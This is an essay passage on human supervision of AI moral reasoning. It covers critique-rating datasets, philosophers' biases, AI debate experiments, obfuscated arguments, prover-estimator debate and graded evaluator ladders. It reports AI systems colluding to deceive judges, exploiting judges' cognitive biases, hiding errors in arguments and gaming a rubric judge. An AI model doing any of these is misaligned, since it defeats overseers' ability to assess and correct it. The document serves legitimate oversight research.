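Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that people can often agree about arguments even when they can't agree about conclusions. For example, nobody can show whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Suppose Alice proposes it, and Bob replies either that it gives the wrong verdict in trolley cases or that it breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. A judge can see that the trolley objection is more central to the theory, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute, without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection would hardly matter. Cooper and colleagues therefore also think arguments are easier to judge in context, where the judge can see what a position's defender has already conceded.

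Each entry in the dataset pairs a text defending some position with a critique of it. The September 2025 version has 951 critiques, about half of them by language models, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique succeeds against those claims. Reporting that most philosophers disagree with the position adds nothing to the strength score. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of one's confidence in the position that the critique should remove. For example, a critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends should remove a quarter. The other scales are correctness, clarity, dead weight (padding), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an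 overall score.

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the researchers used her scores as the standard and measured how far other raters departed from them. They call this measure a loss. It is a weighted average of the differences on the scales, with the overall score counting for half, and a lower loss means closer agreement with Cooper's scores.

| Second rater | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
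|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Three people who rated the critiques separately matched Cooper's ratings more closely than GPT-5, the best model tested, but were still some way from perfect agreement.

The researchers then had raters discuss their scores. Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They discussed the results for seven or eight hours over two meetings, with instructions to change a score only because of a consideration about the critique itself and never just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's eventual average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed from the same average by 0.169. Cooper reduced her difference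 from 0.123 to 0.077 just by rechecking her ratings before the meetings. She could see the best models' ratings while she did so, but felt that they added little.

These figures somewhat overstate the experts' agreement, since the average includes their own scores and people who argue for hours may converge for social reasons despite their instructions. The stronger evidence is that the raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. A supervisor of ethical inquiry needs to be able to judge an argument separately from its conclusion in this way. For example, two officials who disagree about banning insect farming could still agree that the point about fish feed is a serious objection to the report.

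Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters couldn't agree how far the proposal already accounted for this obvious objection. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

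The last disagreement was about an intuition. The position being criticized was that poverty does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique was that it would be strange to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave the critique 0.70 or more overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35. After hours of discussion, they still differed over how compelling the comparison was. Cooper and colleagues found that intuitions caused far less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but added that other raters might have produced a different result.

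### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

David Hume is famous for observing that one can't infer what ought to be the case merely from what is the case. One of the positions in the dataset claims to do it, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The position's author says both premises are purely descriptive, since one is about what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. According to one critique, the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for identifying a fundamental flaw.

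The critique rests on a confusion between reporting a belief and sharing it. A historian can write that Ptolemy believed the sun goes round the Earth without making any claim about the sun. Similarly, someone can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline while thinking that he shouldn't, or that morality is an illusion. The premise uses the word "ought" only to describe what she believes.

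According to another critique in the dataset, the "ought" is in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The argument works only if that premise implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a bold moral claim. The same three experts gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

Opus 4 wrote that the premise about Bertie describes a belief and is grammatically descriptive, which was enough to avoid the mistake, but it still concluded that the premise has hidden moral content. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The example also illustrates the evaluation gap. Many people who first read the argument will feel that something is wrong without being able to say what, and some will be tempted by the mistaken critique. The better critique is much easier to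 recognise when the two are side by side.

Models may misjudge work partly because it is fluent. In one test from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. It gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques, but to only 10 per cent of the human-written ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the dataset's builders had chosen some of the model-written critiques for being hard to judge. Even so, experts had rejected some critiques that an automated judge rated as excellent.

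GPT-5 and Opus 4 are models from 2025, and later ones do better. The earlier models gained little from their "thinking" modes. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the experts rated far apart. Random guessing scored 0.173 on this measure. Thinking reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' best guess was that models learn to think on mathematics and code, and that the habit doesn't carry over. However, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small comparison in which reasoning before answering cut the error of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The weakness that Cooper and colleagues found may therefore have been temporary.

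By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine it with tests of consistency and decision theory into a single score. Rating arguments makes up 60 per cent of that score. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and they estimate the highest achievable score at about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. If that continues, models will start to reach the ceiling on rating arguments in about August 2027.

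Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score for rating arguments is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, even ideal ratings would score only about 85. A model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. The researchers could use this test to detect that a model was catching up with them, but not that it had surpassed them.

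The critiques have a similar limitation. The model-written critiques in the 2025 version were disproportionately weak, and the long ones the raters wrote were almost always strong. So the experts have shown that they can spot poor work and agree about good work at roughly their own level. Researchers could test the evaluation gap more directly by having philosophy undergraduates rate the same critiques and comparing their ratings with the experts', which would serve as the missing answer key.

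The raters are also few and similar. Six people supplied all the ratings in the 2025 version, and Cooper alone supplied almost two thirds. By August 2026, four of the six worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They share interests in decision theory and the risks of AI, and probably many assumptions about what makes an argument good. A group of Kantians, Catholic moral theologians or Confucian scholars might agree with each other just as much but give different scores.

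### How far can experts trust their own judgement?

Agreement between experts is reassuring only if they don't share the same biases. In their 2012 paper *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers for one such bias by varying the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by turning it onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing one person into its path. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities.

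The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected whether they went on to endorse principles such as the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. A search for reflective equilibrium may therefore end in different principles depending on which cases came up first.

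In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried harder to find an advantage for experts. They added a choice between two rescue plans and described the same outcomes either as people saved or as people dying. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case, made no difference. Philosophers who already knew the puzzles, had held a settled opinion, or claimed expertise on the issue were no less susceptible.

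Williamson defended philosophical expertise in 2011, before these studies appeared. He argued that philosophical training probably improves how people handle thought experiments, and that those who doubt it need evidence about trained philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have since supplied some. Regina Rini replied in 2015 that their test was unfair because philosophers already know the trolley problem. A layperson judges it afresh, while a philosopher may be recalling old judgements or thinking about the literature. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested specialists in ethics for five well-known biases, and reported in 2022 that the specialists showed some of them but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

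The studies also measured quick verdicts about cases, which are only part of supervision. A supervisor can see what is wrong with the objection about Aunt Dahlia without having any intuition about trolleys. The bias should do the most damage when a supervisor judges a moral premise or weighs a whole case. This is a practical problem in those tasks because the AI that writes the report chooses the order and the wording. A report that opens with a vivid description of larvae in boiling water may get a different verdict from one that opens with the farmers, even if the contents are identical. Supervisors who can't eliminate the effect can still measure it by giving the same material to different people in different orders.

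Tiredness is a more ordinary source of error. In the comments on the Daily Nous post about AI-written philosophy, Matthew Braham described marking 49 students' answers to one ethics exam question and then having Claude mark them. He decided that Claude had done better. He had been lenient towards neat handwriting, harsh in some stretches and generous in others, and had missed things. This is one person's account of marking short answers with a marking scheme, but a supervisor reading many AI reports will get tired in the same way.

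Experts may also change their standards as AI improves. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed sixteen philosophy scholars for three years. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been refusing to give the machines credit, or they may have learned, from seeing competent arguments produced so easily, that such competence was never what they most valued. It is hard to know from sixteen people, but a supervisor who raises their standard whenever an AI meets it will never notice when the AI's work becomes better than their own.

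### Judging the source instead

People who can't assess an argument often ask who is making it. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who has to choose between two disagreeing experts but can't judge the technical claims of either. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: how the experts argue with each other, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

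Most of this evidence gets weaker when the expert is an AI giving moral advice. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one side answers every objection promptly while the other struggles. Goldman warns that a polished debater can give this impression without knowing more, and language models are nearly always polished. He also points out that agreement adds little if the people agreeing would have followed their leader whatever the leader said. If a thousand copies of one model endorse a ban on insect farming, their agreement adds little for much the same reason. Third parties can help only if they are competent to assess the AI, and the supervisor's difficulty in assessing it was the original problem. The supervisor can find out who trained the model and what they stood to gain, but the company may not know all the biases it introduced in training.

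Goldman thinks track records are the most promising way for novices to judge experts. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. No similar observation can test a moral judgement. People can check some claims in an AI's moral advice, such as figures about farms, summaries of the law and inferences from stated premises. Frequent errors in these are a reason to trust the rest of the advice less, but a model that gets them right may still have poor moral judgement. Shulman's plan to choose AIs by their record in mathematics, science and forecasting could therefore select a model with poor moral judgement too.

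People can also check a model's answers for consistency without knowing which answers are right. For their index, Cooper and colleagues ask a model how probable some conceptual claim is, and ask another copy of it how probable it is that this claim and a second one are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. If the model's answers break this rule, a person who knows nothing about the subject can tell that its reasoning is flawed, but answers that follow the rule can still be wrong.

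In his case against AI-written submissions, Schwitzgebel treats an expert's authorship as what he calls evidence about evidence, a reason to expect a good argument before one has assessed it. He thinks this holds even if an AI would have written exactly the same text. The name of a good journal is similar evidence, since it shows that several experts have already judged the paper worthwhile. He also thinks that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they are unaware of, so an expert who approves an AI's draft may not notice what it lacks.

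The Daily Nous commenters mostly disputed what follows from this. Dale Miller argued that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such good evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. Another commenter, Grumpy Logician, replied that published papers vary widely in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respected, but saw no clear reason to prefer an unknown human to an AI.

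Eli Alshanetsky accepted that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence, but objected that journals have no public way to verify that the expert chose them. A rule requiring human authorship would depend on pledges and on editors' sense of what sounds human. Braham had colleagues try to tell human hotel reviews from AI ones, and they were right between 53 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. He concedes that longer philosophical texts are easier to identify, but expects that to change.

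Braham also asked whether anyone would refuse to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because an AI had found it. Lin replied that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas philosophy usually has no clear, verifiable answer. Braham thought this conceded too much, because philosophers can check some results, such as whether Kant's different statements of his basic moral principle are equivalent. He seems right about those. Schwitzgebel's evidence matters most for other claims, where a reader can't verify the argument and has to decide whether it is worth the effort.

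For those claims, however, his argument assumes that human experts think differently from language models and better than them. A commenter called Matt doubted that either part of this is true even now. If models became better than experts on some class of questions, the assumption would fail for those questions. AI authorship would then count in a text's favour, and experts might make the AI's text worse by rewriting it. The argument also doesn't help a supervisor choose between two AI-written reports.

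Difficult AI-written passages can be hard to deal with because the reader may not trust that they make sense. One commenter, who goes by Meme, gave Claude half-written papers to continue and sometimes could not follow its reasoning. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and kept working at it, but had no such confidence in Claude's. Supervisors who give up on such passages will miss the AI's best ideas whenever those are hard to follow, but persisting may waste hours on nonsense.

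## How much can AI critics and debate help a human judge?

A supervisor who can't follow an AI's reasoning can ask another AI to look for mistakes in it. This should help most with finding objections, since people can often recognise a good objection they would not have thought of. The supervisor still makes the final judgement, though, and the second AI can also be wrong.

### From critique to debate

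In AI critique, one model writes an answer, such as the report recommending a ban on insect farming. Another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, reads it and lists the flaws it finds. The supervisor reads both texts and accepts the report, rejects it or sends it back for revision. A developer can use these decisions in training by rewarding the writer when the supervisor accepts its report and the critic when the supervisor upholds an objection.

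Critics make mistakes too, like the plausible objection about Aunt Dahlia that Cooper and colleagues scored at or near zero. A supervisor might therefore want another model to criticise the critic, and another to criticise that one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this idea and proposes that two AI systems keep answering each other until a human judge has heard enough to decide.

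In their version, both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The system arguing for Alaska points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can assess these points even if they wouldn't have thought of them.

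A debate like this follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, and it is informative only if both sides make their best arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

They also give a mathematical version, in which the judge is a computer program that can only do quick calculations. If one AI presents an argument, the program can settle questions whose answers have proofs that are quick to check. If an opponent can reply, the first AI needs an argument that the program will accept whatever the reply. Each extra round of replies lets the program judge harder questions. With enough rounds, it can judge every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof assumes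 that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake in its own small task.

Whether debate works with human judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They presented the claim as a hypothesis to test, and acknowledged that someone could believe it for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it for complex moral questions.

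### What happens when people judge debates

Early experiments let the debaters read and quote from a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped human judges substantially in this setup. More recent studies use questions on which people already have opinions or might form them.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, with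 gains of about seven points in both groups. With a single adviser, accuracy was roughly unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

The results for the single adviser also matter for AI critique. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, the judge switched 75 per cent of the time. When the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge ended up wrong 51 per cent of the time. Advisers were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but not by a large margin. A critic that attacks everything it reads could similarly talk a supervisor out of correct verdicts, although the supervisor would at least have the original argument to weigh against the criticism. The danger may grow as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a single adviser when the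 adviser was stronger, which made the judges less accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as quantum computers or mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a session with a single adviser. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and part of the gain from debate may reflect the unusually low starting point.

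Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges talk to each other for up to ten minutes after the debate added nothing. This suggests that a panel should record its members' separate verdicts before they talk. It doesn't show that the long expert discussions in Cooper and colleagues' project were useless, because these judges were lay people who talked only briefly.

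The least encouraging results come from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges picked the culprit only about half the time. In most of the debates, the researchers had told one side to use jargon, extra length, fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening facts. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

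Liu and colleagues made the task hard on purpose. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had most often suspected, and the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two of the four stories, and those stories may have been easier.

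The two 2026 studies differ on how well judges' confidence predicts their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. In the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Feeling certain after a debate is therefore a poor reason for a supervisor to skip further checks.

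Debate also requires two systems that really oppose each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. They tested debate and three other oversight methods with AI judges. Elasky and colleagues note that all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If the same holds for human judges, debate would extend the period in which people can supervise AI, but not indefinitely.

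### Does training the judge help?

Irving and colleagues suggested that people might learn to judge debates better through teaching or practice. If a short course greatly improved their judging, that would be a strong reason to train supervisors. But none of the three recent studies with human judges compared trained people with untrained ones.

The closest evidence comes from the backgrounds that participants reported in Liu and colleagues' study. Those who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than the others. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who knew them least. Familiarity with the particular rhetorical trick did not protect participants against it.

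This is weak evidence against training. The participants were online volunteers who reported their own backgrounds, and competitive debating may teach the wrong habits. Competition judges penalise a debater who leaves an argument unanswered, but under Irving and colleagues' rules a debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if it ignores every other point. An experienced debate judge would have to unlearn the habit of penalising unanswered arguments, so a short course designed for AI debates could work even where general experience doesn't.

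Such a course should probably not concentrate on spotting rhetoric. The 30 per cent of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it, but no better at finding the culprit. Judges who distrust a wordy debater will go wrong when that debater is right. Teaching attention to evidence looks more promising, since judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. But most of that difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, and in another story these judges did slightly worse than the others. In ethics, the nearest equivalent might be teaching people to ask which premise an objection attacks and whether the argument still works without that premise.

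Skilled judges may also need a different format from unskilled ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. The weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better on average with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did slightly worse. If the same holds for people, training would help supervisors benefit more from debate, but they might have to switch to the cooperative format as the gap between their ability and the models' grows. Two advisers who share a mistake could then agree on it without anyone objecting.

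Researchers could directly test whether training helps people assess critiques. They could train a randomly chosen half of a group, show everyone AI debates about critiques that experts have already rated, and see which half's ratings came closer to the experts'.

### What changes in ethics

Almost all debate experiments use questions with known answers because, as Carro and colleagues explain, changing someone's mind about a subjective question doesn't by itself show that their judgement has improved. The one exception they mention is their own earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions but had only AI judges and measured persuasion, not accuracy. The effect described in its title could skew moral debates between copies of one model. If the model leans towards banning insect farms, the copy arguing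 against a ban may be less persuasive, and the judge would have no easy way to tell.

Moral debates also lack the hidden text that helped judges in the early experiments. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. A debate about insect farms could teach a supervisor a good deal about fly biology, but it could not reveal a fact that settles whether a small chance of suffering outweighs a farmer's livelihood. Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, we can't infer from this who will win when both sides sincerely hold defensible views. Irving and colleagues do allow a debater to argue that nobody can settle the question, and want judges to reward this argument when it succeeds, which may happen often in ethics.

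In a debate between AIs over the insect-farming report, the supervisor would still have to judge how much each objection matters. Suppose one AI defends the ban and another opposes it. The report's main principle is that a society should give up an activity that may cause severe suffering if doing so requires little sacrifice. The opponent argues that this principle would also forbid spraying crops with pesticides. The supervisor doesn't have to think of this example, but does have to see that it threatens the whole report. A supervisor who took it for a side issue about pesticides would give it too little weight.

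The advocate replies that giving up pesticides would mean losing a great deal of food, so the principle doesn't forbid them. The supervisor has to tell whether the advocate has just invented this exception to rescue the principle from an awkward case, as people often do. It hasn't, because the principle allowed for such losses from the start. A supervisor who missed this would wrongly give the point to the opponent.

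The opponent then argues that a ban would also have a drawback, because fish farms would have to feed their stock more wild-caught fish. The advocate answers that they could use soya. The supervisor has to notice that the dispute is now about facts, and ask for figures instead of trusting whichever side sounds more certain.

Next, the opponent says that most people swat flies without guilt, so a principle that treats flies as possible victims must be mistaken. The advocate replies that people have often felt nothing for beings whose suffering they later took seriously. Both are reasonable moves in the search for reflective equilibrium. The supervisor has to decide whether to give up the intuition or the principle, and two careful supervisors could decide differently.

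Finally, the opponent accepts that the farms may be wrong but says the government could regulate them. The advocate objects that nobody knows what a good life for a larva would be, so no rules could guarantee one. The report still has no premise about when the state may forbid something, and that gap should decide the debate. A supervisor who has been siding with the advocate may not notice it, because the objection sounds like an answer.

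With the debate, the supervisor didn't have to find the objections, but still had to judge whether each point was relevant, whether each reply was adequate and how much an intuition should count, all of which philosophers practise. The debate also covered one consideration at a time. Irving and colleagues think this works when considerations combine simply, like numbers in a sum, but are unsure whether it works in general. It may not work here, because larvae, wild fish and livelihoods have no agreed common unit.

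### When nobody can find the flaw

The opponent in that debate could always say what was wrong. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that in debates with human debaters and human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

One of their examples uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors may take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, and will probably lose if it challenges a range at random.

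Something similar can happen in ethics. Suppose an AI argues that killing one person is less bad than killing some larger number of chimpanzees, that killing those chimpanzees is less bad than killing a still larger number of monkeys, and so on through forty kinds of animal down to flies. It concludes that killing enough flies is worse than killing a person. Many people would be sure that one of the steps is wrong without being able to say which. They are in a worse position than the honest debater, because no quick test shows that the argument contains an error, and its conclusion might be true.

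*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness, which is that the original theory could require an honest debater to do an impossibly long calculation. Its method avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, but this gives up much of the advantage of a short debate.

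*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer method. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and breaks that claim down further, until the remaining claims are simple enough for a human to judge. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

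Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that the argument fails and give each step a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimate will probably be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover again hides the error among ten smaller claims, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from hiding an error it can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with moderately more computing power than a dishonest prover can beat it on average. In a 2026 revision, they corrected an error in their main theorem.

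An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the separate claims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

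Moral arguments are often less stable than this. The insect-farming report has five premises once the missing one about state power is added, and its argument fails if any of them is false. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the argument has up to a 50 per cent chance of failing, so ρ is 5, and ρ rises with every premise added. For a long chain of reasoning, the method therefore saves little work compared with checking every step. A case for the ban that rested on several independent grounds, such as suffering, healthy functioning and non-violence, would be more stable.

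The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe choice, but it may not be in ethics. If an unstable argument correctly shows that a common practice is wrong, rejecting the argument lets the practice continue.

Two other assumptions may fail in ethics. The theory assumes that an honest prover knows the right answer to every claim it makes, but nobody can confirm that an AI knows the right answers to moral questions. The theory also treats human verdicts on the simplest claims as correct. But the claim that it is wrong to kill one larva may not be simple, since in reflective equilibrium the verdict on it depends partly on a person's other beliefs. The AI systems could also learn to win by exploiting the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers' verdicts.

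## Can AI evaluators replace the human judge?

If human verdicts are biased and AI systems can learn to exploit the bias, one response is to ask people for fewer verdicts. In a chain of evaluators, humans judge only the first generation of AI, and each generation then judges the next. Carl Shulman would choose AIs by their record on questions whose answers can be checked, and then trust them on ethics. In formal verification, a computer program checks the inferences.

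### Grading the next generation

Adelstein calls his version of the chain the "escalating ladder". In it, human philosophers design the first tests of philosophical skill, and developers modify their AIs to do better on them. The graders score the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. An AI that concluded the Earth was flat would still lose marks, because its reasoning must have gone badly wrong somewhere.

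The plan needs at least five premises:

1. Philosophers can recognise philosophy that is somewhat better than their own.
2. Training an AI to earn higher grades makes its philosophy better.
3. Each generation of AI can also recognise philosophy better than its own.
4. Each generation keeps to the standard that the philosophers set.
5. Philosophy that is better by this standard is closer to the truth.

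Adelstein supports the premise about philosophers with the example of Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to equal. A reader commenting on the Forethought post replied that this was not at all obvious. The example is also weaker than it looks, because people who admire Parfit usually know that other philosophers do too, and have had decades of criticism to read. Philosophers grading a new AI's arguments will have no existing criticism to read. Evidence on the evaluation gap suggests that they will do best if each argument comes with the strongest objections to it.

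Training on grades can work without an answer key, but it easily goes wrong. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories. When a judge scored the stories against a fixed checklist, the scores climbed steadily but the stories stopped getting consistently better, because the model had learned to write what the judge scored highly. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and added a new criterion every hundred training steps. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. So a judge no more capable than the writer can train a better writer, at least in fiction and starting from a low level. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the preferences of non-experts cannot certify expert work, let alone superhuman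 work, a limit that matters more for philosophy.

The same experiments with stories offer some support for the idea that AIs can recognise work that is better than their own. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and pick its favourite by comparing every pair. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, usually preferred the favourite to a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion-parameter model. If this continues, AIs will become better judges as they become better writers.

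But the best of several attempts is still something the model can write. A ladder needs each AI to recognise work that it could not have produced in any number of attempts, and the evidence that AIs can do this is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark other models. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. The limit is less strict in philosophy, since an AI that reads a whole argument may be persuaded to change its mind, but it could still mark down a successor for seeing something it had missed.

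Even good AI graders may gradually change the standard. Suppose the second generation slightly prefers moral arguments with numerical estimates. The third learns to supply them, and by the sixth an argument without an expected-value calculation can't get a high grade. Human readers would see reports that look increasingly rigorous and might not realise that a preference for numbers had replaced the philosophers' judgement.

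If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the standard, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten preserve it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Each step would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable for the whole chain to have a 95 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these probabilities for philosophy. The steps may not be independent, since developers would probably use similar methods each time. In the extreme case where all ten succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 95 per cent, but a failure would affect every generation in the same way, so later graders would probably miss it.

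Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that recursive self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. One reason to share his doubt is that errors accumulate, so a method that is quite reliable at each step can still be unreliable over ten.

The remaining premise is about truth. Adelstein admits that competence might lead in several directions, so that an ideal Kantian would be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. He hopes not, because enough competence in biology shows people that evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy may similarly show them which moral theories are true. This comparison assumes that ethics has evidence comparable to the fossils and distribution of species that biologists reasoned from, which is disputed.

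Human experts matter most at the start of the ladder, when they set the standard and can still apply it. They could also keep a set of arguments with agreed ratings and test each later generation of AI evaluators on it. A sudden fall in agreement with those ratings would be a reason to stop and investigate, though it could also mean the AI had become the better judge.

### Do more steps help?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to calculate when a chain works better than direct supervision. Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and borrow the Elo ratings used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

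1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which may not rise at the same rate as general ability. A model may need some minimum ability before its rating starts to rise, and the rating stops rising once the model plays perfectly.

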